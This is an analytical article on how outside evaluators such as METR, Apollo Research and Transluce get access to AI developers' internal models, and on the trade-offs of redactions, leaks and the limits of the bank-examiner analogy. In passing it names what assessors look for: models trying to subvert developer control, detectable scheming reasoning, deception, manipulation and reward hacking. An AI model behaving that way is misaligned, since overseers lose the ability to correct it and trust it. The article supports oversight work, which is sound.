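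Suppose 100 employees can already reach some sensitive material, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% a year. Adding six equally careful evaluators would raise it to 10.1%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a small team adds little to a risk the company already runs. The increase matters more for the most closely held secrets. If only five people know a training method, telling six evaluators more than doubles the number who could expose it.

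Embedded evaluators also lose some privacy. A company can usually monitor the devices it owns, so evaluators who write their test questions on a borrowed laptop may reveal them to the developer, which enclaves are meant to prevent.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In early 2026, METR tried a less intrusive arrangement when it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. Each company could remove or anonymise any such information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

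Each company saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, and none could veto it. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved its own information for release, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

The arrangement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes further. In October, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR therefore studies the private material and publishes its conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

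In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. They have separate tasks:

- **Apollo Research**, in its four-month pilot, is looking for signs that models have tried to subvert their developers' control, and asking whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). It can set its own priorities, but only within that run.
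- **Transluce**, a research organisation, will spend six weeks on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it will review how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.
- **Goodfire**, which studies models' internals, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

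The table compares the main terms. The details of Anthropic's equipment come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes them at length.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | Resources chosen for each assessment |
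| Devices | Company equipment and workspace | A secure environment on OpenAI's premises |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; in Apollo's case, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | METR published its first results three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Freedom to publish | No veto; METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions | Assessors publish independently; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

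OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. Many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

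Narrow access terms improve security, since an assessor who sees only one training run can't leak the details of another, but the assessor would also miss any problem in that other run. OpenAI has accepted weaker findings in exchange for less exposure, while Anthropic has exposed more of its work to a single outside organisation.

METR's position is delicate because it now works with two direct rivals. Company equipment can stop files from passing between them, but not ideas. An evaluator could reveal one company's secret just by asking the other an unusually well-informed question. Separate teams would reduce this risk but would also prevent METR from applying some of what it learns at one company to the other.

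### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even describing what was left out can be difficult, because a clear description may reveal it.

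Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information is reasonable on safety grounds if AI is already advancing too quickly, but a company would also want to withhold it for commercial reasons. A reader who sees only the published version can't tell which motive explains a particular deletion.

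METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact evidence evidently didn't let it remove that conclusion.

It is harder to say whether readers should believe such a conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the study of how people could lose control of AI is still very young, with no agreed way to test whether a powerful system would resist its overseers. Financial auditors can point to an accounting standard, but METR often has to rely on judgement, and it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that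 evidence differently, but they can't check because they can't see it.

As a partial remedy, a second evaluator could compare the public and private versions and report whether each deletion was justified. This would tell the public more about the redactions without publishing the secrets, but it would also give more people access to the secrets.

Delays raise a similar problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Waiting makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit immediately, but much less for a finding that staff ignored a warning, because publishing it would give attackers little help and the company might release its next model in the meantime.

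### What employees may tell an evaluator

An embedded evaluator can learn a great deal by talking to staff. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule prevents an evaluator from publishing an employee's mistake or half-remembered figure as fact. But it also lets the company learn what its employees have told the evaluator. If only two people could have known about a problem, the evaluator may reveal who mentioned it by asking OpenAI for confirmation.

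In October, a month before announcing these terms, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

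Korbak reports being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

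Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still break a rule about what to leave out or how to send information. A company can also enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Deciding between these explanations would require the messages and the policy, which are not public.

The three researchers also fear that what OpenAI said about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator can't report a redaction if nobody mentioned the problem.

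A company could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with its evaluators on written rules for what staff may share and through which channels. Staff would also need someone to ask when they are unsure whether they may disclose something. Such rules would protect secrets better than leaving each employee to guess, and they would make it easier to tell a real breach from a pretext.

### How far the bank-examiner comparison holds

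When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes and rejects this comparison. American bank examiners have legal powers that AI evaluators lack.

| Situation | American bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
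| Getting in | The bank has to admit the examiner | The company invites the evaluator and can end the arrangement |
| Asking questions | Can question a national bank's officers under oath | Depends on the agreed terms and what staff will say |
| Facing obstruction | Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime, with up to five years in prison | Can complain publicly, as far as the contract allows |
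| Forcing a change | The regulator can order changes, fine the bank and remove its managers | Has no such power |
| Leaking trade secrets | A federal examiner can lose the job and spend up to a year in prison | The company can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges for deliberate theft |
| Publishing findings | Examination reports normally stay confidential | Can publish, subject to redactions |

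As the last row shows, bank regulators can keep most of their findings secret because they can force a bank to fix a problem. An AI evaluator mostly has to rely on publicity, so redacting its report takes away much of its influence.

The legal duty of secrecy may deter an examiner from selling a bank's secrets, but it didn't stop hackers from breaching the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). AI evaluators would need good security even if Congress gave them the same duty.

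Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. These ties matter for security as well as independence, since people may speak less carefully around friends. Gyges also objects that METR accepts free tokens worth a lot of money, and that it has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

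But Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison a "malicious lie". Amodei wrote that embedding evaluators had a precedent in banking, which is true, and METR has since published a disagreement with Anthropic. Gyges is right, however, on the central legal point that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

An American banking rule would be easy to copy for AI evaluators. It bars some senior examiners, for a year after they leave the regulator, from working for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. A cooling-off period makes evaluators less likely to go easy on a possible future employer. If it also covers jobs at competing developers, the secrets evaluators remember have time to lose value before they can take those jobs.

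### The deadline for hiring auditors

More outsiders may soon get access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies first committed to this in September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which set no dates. The new deadlines are also voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

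By the same date, each company is supposed to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

None of these published commitments sets a security standard for the auditors, and the standards due in January concern the companies' own controls. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that keeps confidential findings on poorly protected laptops, although the company would have its own reasons to avoid such a firm.

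The deadline could also concentrate risk. Few organisations know how to evaluate frontier models, so several developers may hire the same auditors. A break-in at a shared auditor could expose several developers at once. Requiring auditors to work on the developer's equipment would reduce this danger, but developers only have to hire an auditor by the deadline, not embed one.

Until there is a common standard, each company can put security requirements in its own contracts. It could require that the auditor's access expire automatically and that the auditor report any breach within a fixed time, including a breach that began in work for another client. Reporting that kind of breach would need some care, because the auditor would have to warn one client without revealing another's secrets.
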